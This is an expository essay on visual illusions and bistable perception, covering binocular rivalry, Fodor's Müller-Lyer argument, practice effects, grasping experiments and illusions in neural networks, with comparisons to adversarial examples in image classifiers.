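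If adaptation causes perception to switch, the recent past should influence how long the next percept lasts. Pastukhov and colleagues found that how long and how recently a percept had been visible correlated with the next dwell time, with coefficients of 0.23 to 0.30 for the three displays. Independent samples would show no such correlation, although the patches in Gershman's model give it a short memory.

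Cao, Pastukhov and colleagues (2021), in *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making*, criticize both types of model. Models based on adaptation and noise reproduce Levelt's laws but not the distribution of dwell times when the images are very strong or weak. Sampling models reproduce that distribution but, in their view, not the effects of image strength, though Gershman's simulations did match the revised second law. Neither type explains why a long dwell time tends to follow another long one. Cao and colleagues propose a two-level model in which the winning percept suppresses the evidence that supports it.

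The sampling account is also incomplete. A single sample doesn't indicate how uncertain the observer should be, so some later stage in the brain would have to tally the samples. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave that stage to future work.

### Cues, effort and the frontal cortex

The recent past and the surroundings can both affect which percept people see. *Common contextual influences in ambiguous and rivalrous figures* describes experiments in which people saw an unambiguous version of a figure just before the ambiguous one. The effect depended on how long the preview lasted, and a brief preview had a priming effect. In the valley model, a long preview should favour the other reading, because it tires the cells for the reading shown. *When contexts collide* reports that in binocular rivalry, an image's surroundings have more influence than what came before it. *When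 sounds control sight* describes an effect of learning, in which sounds that people had learned to associate with the images altered the transitions between them.

People can partly control how often the Necker cube reverses, but *What happens in the brain of meditators when perception changes* notes that they can't prevent reversals entirely. They have less voluntary control over binocular rivalry than over ambiguous figures. These limits suggest that switching is not simply a choice about how to describe the picture.

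Brain scans showed that activity in the frontal cortex rose whenever people reported a switch. This once seemed to suggest that high-level areas start the switches, but the reporting itself could have caused the activity. *The No-Report Paradigm* describes how Frässle and colleagues avoided this problem by showing one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. The eyes involuntarily follow whichever motion the person currently sees, so the researchers could detect switches from eye movements, without button presses.

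According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the frontal activity linked to rivalry disappeared almost completely when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity reflected reporting or introspection and did not drive the switches. *Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2014) warned against excluding relevant evidence too quickly. This caution is reasonable because the scans measure changes in blood oxygen and could miss a brief signal from a few cells. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the large frontal response seen in earlier studies triggers the switches.

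Pupil size may pose the same problem. Pupils widen when perception switches, which led some researchers to propose that a burst of the chemical norepinephrine helps cause the switch. *The pupil response to perceptual switches* points out that people in those studies usually had to respond to the switches.

### Small changes and noticed switches

People and classifiers are both sensitive to small changes near a balance point. In the valley example, a tilt of 0.2 raised the time percept A was visible from 50% to 73%. If A had already been visible 95% of the time, the same extra tilt would have raised that only to 98%. A slight rotation of the duck-rabbit matters for the same reason.

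The duck-rabbit is ambiguous to both people and models, so it resembles an image on a decision boundary more than one that an attacker has pushed across it. Adversarial perturbations can also work on images that are clear to people, such as the panda photograph, which lay very close to a network's decision boundary.

A viewer who sees the cube flip also learns that the drawing has two readings, whereas a classifier's single answer gives no sign of the ambiguity. Switches are most frequent when the readings are evenly balanced. The dress and the Coffer figure are more deceptive because many people see only one version and have no reason to suspect another.

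People who look at a Necker cube for half a second will usually see only one version, so they don't notice that the figure is ambiguous. A cue could influence which version they see, and someone could use this to steer a hurried viewer. But the viewer would be wrong only if the scene had one correct interpretation, as a real wire cube does because one face is nearer, unlike in a drawing of it.

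## Whether knowledge or practice weakens an illusion

Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer figure and is certain they are equal still sees the one with spreading fins as longer. By contrast, people who learn that the Necker cube has two readings can usually see both. Whether knowledge weakens an illusion matters for the comparison with adversarial examples because a weakness is less serious if a warning is enough to remove it. Practice might help even when a warning doesn't, and experiments on this go back more than a century.

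### Fodor's argument from the Müller-Lyer lines

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn both used the persistence of the Müller-Lyer illusion to argue that vision works independently of what people believe. Amir and Firestone quote the relevant passages, which contain an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The observer believes that the two lines are equal.
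2. The lines still look unequal.
3. If vision could use the observer's belief, the lines would look equal.
4. Therefore, vision cannot use that belief.

Fodor thought of vision as a module, a specialized part of the mind that can use only a restricted range of information. The opposing view, called cognitive penetrability, is that beliefs or knowledge can change how things look. The question also mattered to Fodor because of science. If theories shaped perception, supporters of rival theories might see different things in the same experiment. The illusion suggested to Fodor that observation can be neutral, because the look of the world is "peculiarly unaffected by how one knows it to be".

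The second premise is true but imprecise. Suppose one of two equal lines looks 20% longer than the other before a person measures them and 15% longer afterwards. The belief has removed a quarter of the illusion, but the lines still look unequal, and the person might not notice the change. The third premise assumes that if the belief could affect vision at all, its effect would be large. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only one belief about one figure. The general claim that beliefs cannot affect vision needs more support, and a single clear exception would refute it.

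### Reports that beliefs change what people see

Many researchers have reported that beliefs, desires, emotions or similar states influence perception. In 1947, Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that the effect was stronger in poor children. Later experiments reproduced it only when people judged the coins from memory. Interest in such effects faded, then returned in the 1990s. Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 160 papers since 1995 that reported such effects. They argue that none of these papers provides compelling evidence, because each has at least one of six problems.

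| Problem | Reported effect | Firestone and Scholl's reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Looking only for confirmation | A room looks darker to people who have thought about unethical acts | The effect also occurred in a test where it should have cancelled out |
| Judgement mistaken for perception | A target looks farther away after someone throws a heavy ball at it | The effect disappeared when people reported only how far away the target looked |
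| Guessing the purpose of the experiment | A hill looks steeper to someone wearing a heavy backpack | The effect disappeared when people had another explanation for the backpack |
| Differences between the images | A Black face looks darker than a White face of equal average brightness | The difference remained in blurred pictures that most people thought showed faces of the same race |
| Attention | People can choose to reverse the Necker cube | The reversals depend on which corner they attend to |
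| Memory | Words about morality are easier to recognize | Recognition requires memory as well as vision |

In the test with the darkened room, Firestone and Scholl had people match the room's brightness to real grey patches. If unethical thoughts make everything look darker, the patches should look darker too, and people's choices should not change. They chose darker patches anyway, so the original effect can't have been a change in how the room looked. The same reasoning applies to art historians' old suggestion that El Greco painted figures too tall because an eye defect stretched everything he saw. The defect would have stretched the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out.

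Firestone and Scholl's list of problems is most convincing where someone has repeated the experiment with the problem removed. For many of the other papers, they show only that a simpler explanation is possible, and they acknowledge having fewer such repetitions for attention than for the other problems. Their 2016 paper, *Cognition does not affect perception*, was published with 34 commentaries and started a large debate.

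One of the replies, *Memory colours affect colour appearance* (Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner, 2016), defends research on memory colour, the influence of an object's usual colour on how it looks. In some experiments, people judged a grey picture of a banana to be over 20% yellow. Valenti and Firestone, in *Finding the “odd one out”*, describe such effects as the strongest and most complete evidence that knowledge changes appearance. Firestone and Scholl object that a tint of this size should be obvious, yet they predict that readers who look at a grey banana will see no yellow. Witzel and colleagues reply that none of the six problems applies to their experiments, and they present a Bayesian model in which memory and perception plausibly interact. A casual look at a picture is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it is strange that such a large effect is so hard to see.

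### Present beliefs and long learning

If grey bananas do look yellow, the tint would come from years of seeing yellow bananas, so it doesn't show that vision uses what a person believes at the time. A participant can know that the picture is grey and still see the tint, just as someone can know that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal and still see one as longer. Memory colour would then be evidence that long experience changes appearance and that a present belief doesn't undo the change.

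Firestone and Scholl describe an experiment by Peterson and Gibson that separates the effects of knowledge and experience. When a picture can be divided into object and background in two ways, people are more likely to see a familiar outline, such as a woman in a skirt, as the object. Turning the picture upside down removes this preference, even for people who know what the inverted shape is. If knowledge caused the preference, these people should still have shown it. Instead, experience seems to have made vision more sensitive to certain outlines in their usual orientation.

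Many explanations of illusions already depend on slow learning. A prior for slow motion might come from years of watching things move, and growing up in a Himba village might weaken the café wall illusion. Fodor's argument doesn't rule out such influences, because it concerns what happens when someone learns a fact and looks again soon after.

### Whether a Bayesian observer would ignore the ruler

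In a Bayesian account, beliefs can influence vision without having a visible effect, because stronger evidence can outweigh them. Suppose that early visual processing reports one line as 20% longer, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A belief further up the system says that the difference is zero, but with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best combination weights each source by one divided by its variance:

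estimate = (20/2² + 0/10²) / (1/2² + 1/10²) = 19.2%

The belief has reduced the illusion by less than one point, a change nobody would notice. On this account, the third premise of Fodor's argument is false, because vision could use the belief and the lines would still look unequal.

However, someone who has measured the lines with a ruler is much more certain than that. If the standard deviation of the belief is 1 point instead of 10, the same formula gives an estimate of 4%, and the illusion almost disappears. The Bayesian reply therefore works only if the belief that reaches vision is much weaker than the one the person holds. Fodor is then partly right, because a system that discards most of the evidence from a ruler is nearly closed to it.

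A Bayesian could also say that vision estimates something other than what the ruler measures. If Gregory is right that the fins trigger depth scaling, vision may be estimating the sizes of two corners in space, and the lengths of two lines on paper are weak evidence about those sizes. This would explain why believing the lines are equal has no effect, but not why people can't switch to estimating the lines on the paper when asked about them.

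### A century of practice experiments

The best-known evidence that an illusion can weaken in adults comes from repetition. Psychologists call this weakening "illusion decrement". Dewar (1965), in *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement*, reviews the early work, beginning with Judd's experiments, published in 1902 and 1905. Two observers repeatedly adjusted a Müller-Lyer figure over many days, without feedback on their accuracy. After nearly 1,000 trials, the illusion had disappeared for both.

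Later experiments found that much of the decline happens quickly. In *Illusion decrement in intersecting line figures* (1972), Coren and Girgus had 40 students each study one of four figures carefully for five minutes. The figures were the Müller-Lyer and three others, in which parallel lines look tilted, a straight line looks bent, or the two halves of an interrupted line look misaligned. Students adjusted their figure at the start and then once a minute. All four illusions weakened by about 45%. The decline seemed to be levelling off by the end, when every illusion was still clearly present.

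Each student made only six adjustments, so the decline doesn't require hundreds of trials. Judd's results show that it doesn't require feedback from an experimenter either, although Seashore and colleagues found in 1908 that feedback speeds it up. People may get some feedback from their own eyes. Coren and Girgus mention evidence that rapid eye movements across the figure miss their targets, and that these misses help weaken the illusion.

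The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and his collaborator Fishback thought that improvement without feedback couldn't be learning. They proposed that looking at the figure gradually changes the brain tissue that represents it, which shifts the apparent positions of the fins. Moed tested this in 1959 by turning the figure around on alternate trials, so that the changes should have cancelled out. The illusion still declined. Other researchers put gold foil on the visual cortex of monkeys, or mica plates into that of cats, to disturb the electric currents that Köhler's theory relied on. The animals could still perform visual tasks they had learned earlier. Dewar concludes that the decline is better understood as learning.

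Practice with one figure also weakens the illusion in others, at least in similar ones. Judd found that practice with fins at 45 degrees helped with fins at 90 degrees, and vice versa. *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining* tested practice with a version that has circles instead of fins, and Dewar reports that this weakened the ordinary illusion too. Rudel and Teuber found that the effect of practice also transferred between touch and sight. But turning a practised figure around could bring the illusion back to nearly its original strength, and a little more practice then removed it again.

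The gain from practice also wears off. Mountjoy found that the illusion had partly returned after 48 hours and fully returned after six months. Two of the people Seashore and colleagues had trained came back after two years, and their illusions were as strong as ever.

### Changed appearance, strategy or attention

A person may adjust the lines more accurately without seeing them any differently. Someone who knows that the line with spreading fins looks longer than it is can compensate by setting it a little longer than looks right. The improvement in the practice experiments could therefore reflect a change in judgement rather than perception, a confusion on Firestone and Scholl's list.

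In a 1965 experiment, Mountjoy told one group of people how the illusion works, told a second group the opposite, and told a third group nothing. The correctly informed group made almost no error after fewer than 25 trials. The misinformed group didn't improve, and the third group improved by an intermediate amount. It is much more likely that the informed group learned to compensate than that the illusion nearly disappeared, because anyone who has just heard the same explanation can look at the figure and see that the lines still look unequal. If the results did measure how the lines looked, they would be strong evidence against Fodor, because a single sentence would have nearly abolished the illusion.

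Day compared the two possibilities more directly by varying the instructions. People who had to make the lines *look* equal showed no improvement over 50 trials, while people who had to make them *physically* equal did improve. This suggests that practice changes people's strategy but not how the lines look to them. Dewar finds the result hard to understand because many other experiments had asked about appearance and found that the illusion declined, as Coren and Girgus did later.

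Some of that decline may come from how it was measured. Dewar reports that Parker and Newbigging found it only when the adjustable line began every trial too short, or began some trials too short and others too long. When the line always began too long, or always began equal in length to the other line, they found no decline in 96 trials. A real change in how the lines look should have appeared whatever the starting point.

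Attention can change how long the lines look. Benussi found in 1904 that the illusion was much weaker when people concentrated on the horizontal line than when they took in the figure as a whole. The averaging account of the illusion predicts this. In the earlier example with 10 cm lines, the distance between the fin tips made up a quarter of the estimate, and the lines looked about 15% different in length. If practice in isolating the line reduces that share to an eighth, the lines look 10.35 cm and 9.65 cm long, a difference of about 7%.

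Noelting's interviews fit this explanation. People whose illusion had declined tended to report that the task was tiring, while those who hadn't improved said it took little effort. But deciding to concentrate isn't always enough. Judd's two observers thought from the beginning that they were ignoring the fins completely, but their settings showed that they were not.

Dewar tested the attention account by training some people on a figure with a 60-degree angle between the fins and others on one with a 120-degree angle. The narrower angle produces a stronger illusion. Everyone then judged one of the two figures. Those who had practised on the 60-degree figure had a smaller illusion with the 120-degree figure than people who had practised on the 120-degree figure itself. Dewar takes this to mean they had learned to attend to the horizontal line, a skill they could use on either figure.

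Another explanation is that they had learned a fixed correction. People who practise on a stronger illusion need a larger correction, and applying it to a weaker illusion would remove more of the error. A control image without fins would help distinguish this from better attention, which should leave people accurate on plain lines. A fixed correction would make them err in the direction opposite to the illusion. Köhler and Fishback found that some people ended their practice with a reversed illusion, which looks like overcorrection, although random variation around zero would also produce some reversed scores.

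Firestone and Scholl would not count better attention as cognitive penetration, since they regard moving attention as a change in the input to vision, like moving the eyes. This distinction is reasonable for studying how the mind is organized, but it matters less to someone who wants to escape an illusion and can do so by shifting attention.

### Radiologists and other trained viewers

Laboratory practice lasts for minutes or weeks, but some jobs involve years of careful looking. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) tested 44 medical imaging specialists and a comparison group of 107 students, mostly of psychology. The specialists had an average of 12 years' experience and included radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers who write reports on scans.

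Participants chose the larger or longer of two shapes in four illusions. In 20 trials per illusion, the figure made the smaller shape look larger, so a lower score meant a stronger illusion. The true difference between the shapes ranged from 2% to 18% for the Ebbinghaus figure and the Shepard tables (two table tops that seem to have different shapes even when identical), and from 4% to 36% for the other two illusions.

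| Illusion | Correct answers, specialists | Correct answers, students |
|---|---|---|
| Ebbinghaus | 49% | 29% |
| Ponzo | 61% | 52% |
| Müller-Lyer, true difference of 28% or 36% | 96% | 87% |
| Müller-Lyer, true difference of 4% to 20% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Shepard tables | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These scores give a rough idea of the size of the illusions if we assume that people are always wrong when the true difference is smaller than their illusion and always right when it is larger. On that assumption, the specialists still had sizable illusions, averaging about 10% for the Ebbinghaus and 16% for the Ponzo, compared with 14% and 19% for the students.

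The specialists' better performance on the Müller-Lyer illusion may reflect finer discrimination or fewer careless errors rather than a weaker illusion. They did better only when the true difference was large enough for most people to answer correctly, and either would produce that pattern with an illusion of the same size.

Wincza and colleagues suggest that specialists learn to concentrate on one detail of a scan and ignore what surrounds it. They also get immediate feedback, because imaging software lets them measure a tumour or blood vessel just after judging it by eye. Learning to ignore surroundings would explain why the largest difference was in the Ebbinghaus illusion, where the misleading circles are separate from the discs. It could also explain why there was no difference for the Shepard tables, which have no misleading surroundings. Participants had to answer from their first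 impression without trying to see through the illusions, so deliberate correction is less likely than in Mountjoy's experiment, but a habit of attending to details could still operate without deliberate effort.

The study compared existing groups, so it can't show that training caused the difference. People who are good at ignoring distractions might be more likely to choose radiology. To check this, the researchers compared 12 radiography students with 12 psychology students and found no significant difference, but groups this small would probably reveal only a very large one. The specialists were also older (36 on average, compared with 22.5), although age did not predict the scores.

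More experienced specialists were no more accurate than less experienced ones, which is surprising if years of practice weaken the illusions. Wincza told Science in Poland that the effect appears relatively quickly. That is possible and would fit the rapid early decline in the practice experiments, but the result would be the same if the specialists had always been less susceptible. Testing trainees before and after their training would distinguish these explanations.

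A further difficulty is that the researchers excluded 46 people who did badly on four easy trials per illusion, in which the figure made the larger shape look larger still. They removed about a quarter of the specialists and a slightly smaller share of the student group. This check excludes people who aren't paying attention or who always choose the shape that looks smaller. It could also exclude people who hardly experience the illusion, because they would have to detect a true difference of only 2% or 4% without the illusion exaggerating it.

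The specialists' advantage may be limited to tasks of this kind. Wincza and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists were no faster than other people at finding the cartoon character Wally in a crowded picture.

### Warnings and retraining in machine learning

People who know about an illusion still see it, but they can correct for it, as pilots do when they trust their instruments over their eyes. Similarly, the operator of an image classifier who knows that a picture has been altered can overrule the label, but the classifier will still output the wrong one. Practice is more like adversarial training, which greatly reduced the errors of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on the kind of attack it had trained on, but may not protect against other kinds. The benefits of practice are similarly limited in people. Practice on one Müller-Lyer figure helps with others like it, and radiologists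 do better on figures with misleading surroundings but not on the Shepard tables. A retrained network keeps its new settings until someone changes them, whereas people's illusions return within months if they stop practising.

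## Whether size illusions mislead the grasping hand

Pilots have to know about an illusion before they can correct for it, but people may also be able to escape an illusion without knowing about it. Someone who sees a disc as larger than it is might still open their hand by the right amount when they pick it up. The illusion would then mislead the part of the visual system that determines how things look, but not the part that guides the hand.

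### The theory of two visual pathways

Two main pathways lead out of the primary visual cortex, the ventral pathway to the temporal lobe at the side of the brain and the dorsal pathway to the parietal lobe near the top. In the early 1990s, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the ventral pathway serves recognition and conscious judgement, while the dorsal pathway guides movements as they happen. Some people with brain damage can grasp objects accurately but can't recognize their shapes, and others have the opposite problem. Researchers disagree about how clearly these cases support the theory.

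In *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams*, Henke (2024) explains why recognizing objects and grasping them might need separate processing. Recognizing a mug or remembering where it is requires information that stays stable as a person moves around, while picking it up requires constantly updated information about its size and its position relative to the hand. If the dorsal pathway, which guides grasping, ignores an object's surroundings, size illusions that depend on those surroundings should affect grasping much less than judgement.

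### The poker-chip experiment

When people reach for an object, their finger and thumb open wider than the object and then close on it. The widest opening usually comes about three-quarters of the way through the movement and is larger for larger objects, so it shows what size the hand is prepared for before the fingers touch the object.

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, measured how wide 14 people opened their hands to grasp a disc. Two thin discs, like poker chips, sat at the centres of two Ebbinghaus figures, one with small surrounding circles and one with large ones. Sometimes the discs were the same size but looked different, and sometimes they differed in size but looked the same. Half the participants picked up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different, and the other half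 did the reverse, so each choice of disc also showed how the participant judged the sizes.

The illusion determined which disc people picked up, but how wide they opened their hand depended mostly on the disc's real size. They still opened it 1.6 mm wider when small circles surrounded the disc than when large circles surrounded a disc of the same size. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that this difference was about 65% of the effect on judgement, which must therefore have been about 2.5 mm. Many later authors nevertheless cited the result as evidence that the hand is immune to the illusion.

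### Problems with the comparison

People compared two discs when judging size but grasped only one. Franz and colleagues found in 2000 that comparing the discs directly makes the illusion about 50% larger than comparing each one separately with a plain disc. Dividing the 2.5 mm effect on judgement by 1.5 gives about 1.7 mm, almost the same as the effect on the hand. When Franz and colleagues showed one figure at a time, the illusion affected grasping and judgement by similar amounts.

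Later experiments often asked people to show how big a disc looked by holding their finger and thumb apart. People exaggerate differences in size when they do this, so the comparison with grasping is less fair than it seems. In one study, each extra millimetre of real size added about 1.6 mm to the gap between finger and thumb, whereas the opening of a grasping hand typically grows by only about 0.8 mm. An illusion of 1 mm would therefore affect the estimates twice as much as the grasps, even if both relied on the same information. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the illusion's effect on each measure by that measure's response to a real 1 mm difference in size.

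Goodale's group explained the effect on grasping in a way that fit their theory. In the usual figure, the small circles are only a few millimetres from the disc, while the large ones are about a finger's width away. People might treat the circles as obstacles, opening their hand wide enough to clear the small circles but fitting their fingers inside the ring of large ones. This would look like an effect of the illusion even if the disc's true size guided the hand. Goodale reports that the apparent effect disappeared when the gaps were equal. Franz and colleagues repeated the test with more people in 2003 and found that the effect remained.

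### The four-laboratory study

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues tested 144 people in four laboratories to settle the disagreement, and reported the results in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (2016). Reviewers, including supporters of the two-pathway theory, approved the methods before the researchers collected any data. People saw one figure at a time, with a central disc 28, 30 or 32 mm wide, and special glasses blocked their view once they began to reach. The researchers separately varied the size of the surrounding circles and their distance from the disc.

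| Surrounding circles | Average widest opening of the hand |
|---|---|
| Small and near (usual figure) | 69.12 mm |
| Small and far | 68.53 mm |
| Large and near | 68.03 mm |
| Large and far (usual figure) | 67.97 mm |

The usual pair of figures changed how wide the hand opened by 1.15 mm. After correction for how strongly the hand responded to real size, the effect was about 1.25 mm, or 4% of the disc's width. The illusion was almost exactly as large when people matched the disc to a printed circle. Their hands opened wider for small, far circles than for large, near ones, which is the opposite of what should have happened if they were avoiding obstacles.

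For each person, Kopiske and colleagues also chose two discs to look equal inside different rings, although one was on average 1.15 mm wider. If the hand followed real size, it should have opened about 1.1 mm wider for the wider disc. It opened only about 0.3 mm wider, and further measurements showed that the disc still looked wider by about the same amount. The hand therefore seemed to follow the size people saw.

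One result fits less well with the idea that the same estimate of size guides both grasping and matching. If it did, people with a large illusion in one task should have had a large illusion in the other. Even with noisy measurements, the correlation between the two tasks could have been about 0.6. For the three pairs of figures that the researchers compared, it was 0.18, 0.18 and −0.04. Most of the correlations between grasping and the various measures of judgement were statistically significant, but with values this low, the two tasks may use partly different information.

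### Showing one figure or two

Whitwell and Goodale replied that only a display with two figures side by side, as in the 1995 study, can test the theory. They accepted that a single figure affects grasping and judgement equally and that obstacles don't explain this. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues objected in *Do visual illusions affect grasping* (2016) that Goodale's group had itself used single figures when the results seemed to support the theory. They also saw no reason why the hand should ignore the surroundings when there are two figures but not when there is one.

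*Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023) then repeated the two-figure experiment with 24 people while tracking their eyes. On average, one disc had to be 2.6 mm wider than the other for the two to look equal. The illusion had a similar effect when people showed a disc's size with finger and thumb, but no significant effect on their grasps, even after correction for the response to real size.

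If attention explained the difference, people should have looked back and forth between the discs more when estimating size than when grasping, but before they moved their hands, they did so less when estimating. Gaze is only a rough guide to attention, but this result makes attention a less likely explanation. However, the experiment was much smaller than the one in four laboratories, and it was unusual in finding no effect on grasping. Six earlier studies, three of them by Goodale's group, had found effects of between 0.95 and 1.6 mm.

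### Grasping in the Ponzo figure

The evidence that the illusion doesn't mislead the hand is stronger for the Ponzo illusion. Ganel, Tanzer and Goodale (2008), in *A Double Dissociation Between Action and Perception*, placed two objects of slightly different lengths in a Ponzo figure so that the longer one looked shorter, but people's grasps still reflected the real difference. Ozana and Ganel (2020), in *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping*, repeated this with rods long enough to need both hands, and measured the distance between the two index fingers. The Ponzo results in the table come only from trials in which the illusion misled people about which rod was longer.

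| | 21 cm rod | 22 cm rod |
|---|---|---|
| Widest opening when grasping, Ponzo background | 253 mm | 260 mm |
| Widest opening when grasping, plain background | 260 mm | 267 mm |
| Estimate of length with both hands, Ponzo background | 215 mm | 205 mm |

The reversal alone does not show that the hand was immune to the illusion. If the illusion had affected grasping by the equivalent of less than the real difference of 10 mm, the hand would still have opened wider for the longer rod. The comparison with the plain background is better evidence, because the openings differed by 7 mm with or without the illusion. But people could see their hands and the rod throughout, so they might have corrected their grasp as they reached. In one study of two-handed grasping in the Müller-Lyer figure, the illusion affected the hands only when people couldn't see during the reach.

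Some size illusions might not mislead the hand because it uses positions instead of size. *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* describes a theory by Smeets and Brenner in which the brain guides each fingertip to its own point on the object, without needing the distance between the points. People judge the positions of a Müller-Lyer line's ends correctly, so a hand that relies on positions would be accurate. The Ebbinghaus figure, however, shifts the apparent positions of points on the disc's edge, which would explain why it affects grasping when most other size illusions don't. This theory fits the four-laboratory study and the Ponzo results without requiring separate pathways for perception and action.

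### Fast reaches into a hollow face

The hollow mask is harder for the theory to explain, because that illusion changes apparent position. In *Dissociation of perception and action unmasked by the hollow-face illusion*, Króliczak, Heard and colleagues (2006) stuck small magnets to the forehead and cheek of a hollow mask and asked eight people to flick them off as fast as possible. The illusion normally fails at such close range, so each person wore a blurring lens over one eye to preserve it. The researchers blocked all vision once the finger began to move.

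People saw the magnets in front of the plate that held the mask, where they would be on an ordinary face, but their fingers went behind the plate, to where the magnets really were. For the forehead, the flick ended about 7 cm beyond the position people saw, a much larger difference than the millimetres measured in the Ebbinghaus studies. From the start, the finger took a different path than it did towards an ordinary face, so people were not reaching for the illusion and then correcting themselves.

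When people pointed slowly instead, their fingers stopped in front of the plate, as the illusion predicts. The flicks took about 0.5 seconds and the pointing movements about 1.7 seconds. Króliczak and colleagues consider this difference important because slow, deliberate movements may rely on conscious perception. But they had also told people to point to where they *saw* the magnet, which makes pointing a way of reporting the illusion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the speed or the instruction changed the result.

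The flicks missed the magnet about half the time, so they were accurate only on average. In another experiment, people using one eye did not reach nearly far enough. This suggests that the hand movements depended on information from both eyes, such as the angle between their lines of sight, which was too weak to change how the mask looked. In Bayesian terms, this evidence may simply get more weight, relative to the prior that faces are convex, in guiding the hand than in perception.

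### Illusions that don't spread to other judgements

Two conscious judgements about the same figure can also be inconsistent. In *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional*, Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues (2026) had people watch discs move between pairs of arrowheads. If people judged speed by dividing apparent distance by time, a gap that looked 20% longer would make the disc look 20% faster. The direction of the arrowheads strongly affected how far apart they looked, but it had no effect on the disc's apparent speed, which people judged fairly accurately.

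The researchers see this as evidence against Gregory's explanation of the illusion. They think that if the fins triggered depth scaling, other judgements should also use the enlarged distance. However, motion detectors may supply speed without measuring distance, so scaling could affect length alone.

Some illusions do affect movement as well as perception. In *A Population Decoding Framework for Motion Aftereffects on Smooth Pursuit Eye Movements*, Gardner, Tokiyama and Lisberger (2004) had monkeys keep their eyes still for about seven seconds while dots drifted past, then follow a moving target. Their eyes veered away from the direction in which the dots had moved, much as people misjudge a target's direction after watching motion. Simulating adaptation in MT, the motion area that also responded to the rotating snakes, reproduced this error in direction. Because MT supplies signals for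 both perception and eye movements, an error there should affect both.

Henke similarly argues that illusions affect action most when they arise early in visual processing, before the pathways separate. This is plausible, but to test it, researchers need to know where an illusion arises before they measure its effect on the hand. Otherwise, they could explain any effect on action by saying that the illusion must arise early.

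### Adversarial inputs for a system with several outputs

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that illusions mislead the eye but not the hand. A single Ebbinghaus figure misleads both about equally, while the hand seems to resist the Ponzo figure. Results can also vary for the same illusion. In *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* (Bruno and Uccelli, 2024), people picked up a ball after seeing or feeling a larger or smaller one, which usually changes how big the second ball seems. Depending on the conditions, the first ball affected their grasp in the usual direction, in the opposite direction or not at all.

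Henke concludes that the experiments strongly support separate internal estimates for perception and action, but only moderately support separate systems that produce them. Henke thinks one reliable difference between the tasks is enough for the first conclusion. But the same reasoning applied to the moving discs would mean that conscious perception also uses separate estimates for speed and distance. Vision may therefore have many partly independent outputs, not just one for perception and one for action.

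The formal definition of an adversarial example assumes the system has a single output, C(x). If a system has several outputs, each needs its own correct answer, and an input can be adversarial for one but not another. The Ponzo figure, for example, is adversarial for judging length but apparently not for grasping.

People can grasp an object accurately and still be deceived. In the poker-chip experiment, people reached for the disc that the illusion led them to choose, however well their grip matched its size. To make them pick up the wrong object, someone would only need to mislead their judgement.

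## Whether artificial networks see human illusions

Adversarial examples often transfer from one classifier to another. If illusions come from learning what ordinary scenes look like, they might also transfer from people to artificial networks trained on photographs or video. But a network that removes noise from photographs can't describe how a picture looks, so researchers need a measurable definition of what it means for the network to "see" an illusion.

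### Three kinds of evidence

If a network that produces images is given two identical grey patches and returns two different greys, its output has shifted. Researchers can also look for a shift inside a network by training a decoder, a simple program that reads a property such as length from the activity of the network's units. If the decoder reads plain lines correctly but overestimates a line with spreading fins, the network's internal code has shifted. Vision-language models offer a third kind of evidence because they can answer questions about a picture in words.

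Each kind of evidence could have a cause other than an illusion, so each needs its own controls.

| Evidence | Another possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted output | The network distorts every image | The same patches without the inducers |
| Shifted internal code | The decoder fails on any unfamiliar image, or the effect has nothing to do with training | Figures without inducers, and an untrained network |
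| Verbal answer | The model recognizes the figure and repeats what people say about it | New drawings with the inducers removed or reversed, or with a real difference added |

A network's errors should also follow the same pattern as people's. In the tilt illusion, the stripes in a disc seem to lean away from the stripes around them if the two sets differ by about 20 degrees, but towards them if they differ by 70 to 80 degrees. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for networks, recommends checking whether a decoder makes both errors.

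Comparisons between networks and people should also test both under similar conditions. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a reported difference in object recognition that disappeared when the test conditions were more similar.

### Networks trained without language

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video, using footage from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. They then gave it 20 identical copies of a rotating snakes picture. The frames it predicted contained rotation in the direction people see. A control ring with the same shapes and colours, which looks still to people, produced almost no rotation.

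The network had no moving eyes, so a system can make this error without eye movements, although they may contribute to the illusion in people. The illusory rotation appeared only after about 400,000 frames of training, whereas the network could predict a real propeller's motion after about 40,000. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 1,500 images, reports that such networks clearly separated motion illusions from other pictures.

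Brightness illusions appear in even simpler networks. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to remove noise, remove blur or correct for coloured light, then tested them on five grey figures. The noise-removing network shifted the greys in four figures in the direction people see. The other two networks also reproduced most of the illusions, but not the "dungeon" figure, where grey squares look more like their surroundings to people and both networks shifted them the opposite way.

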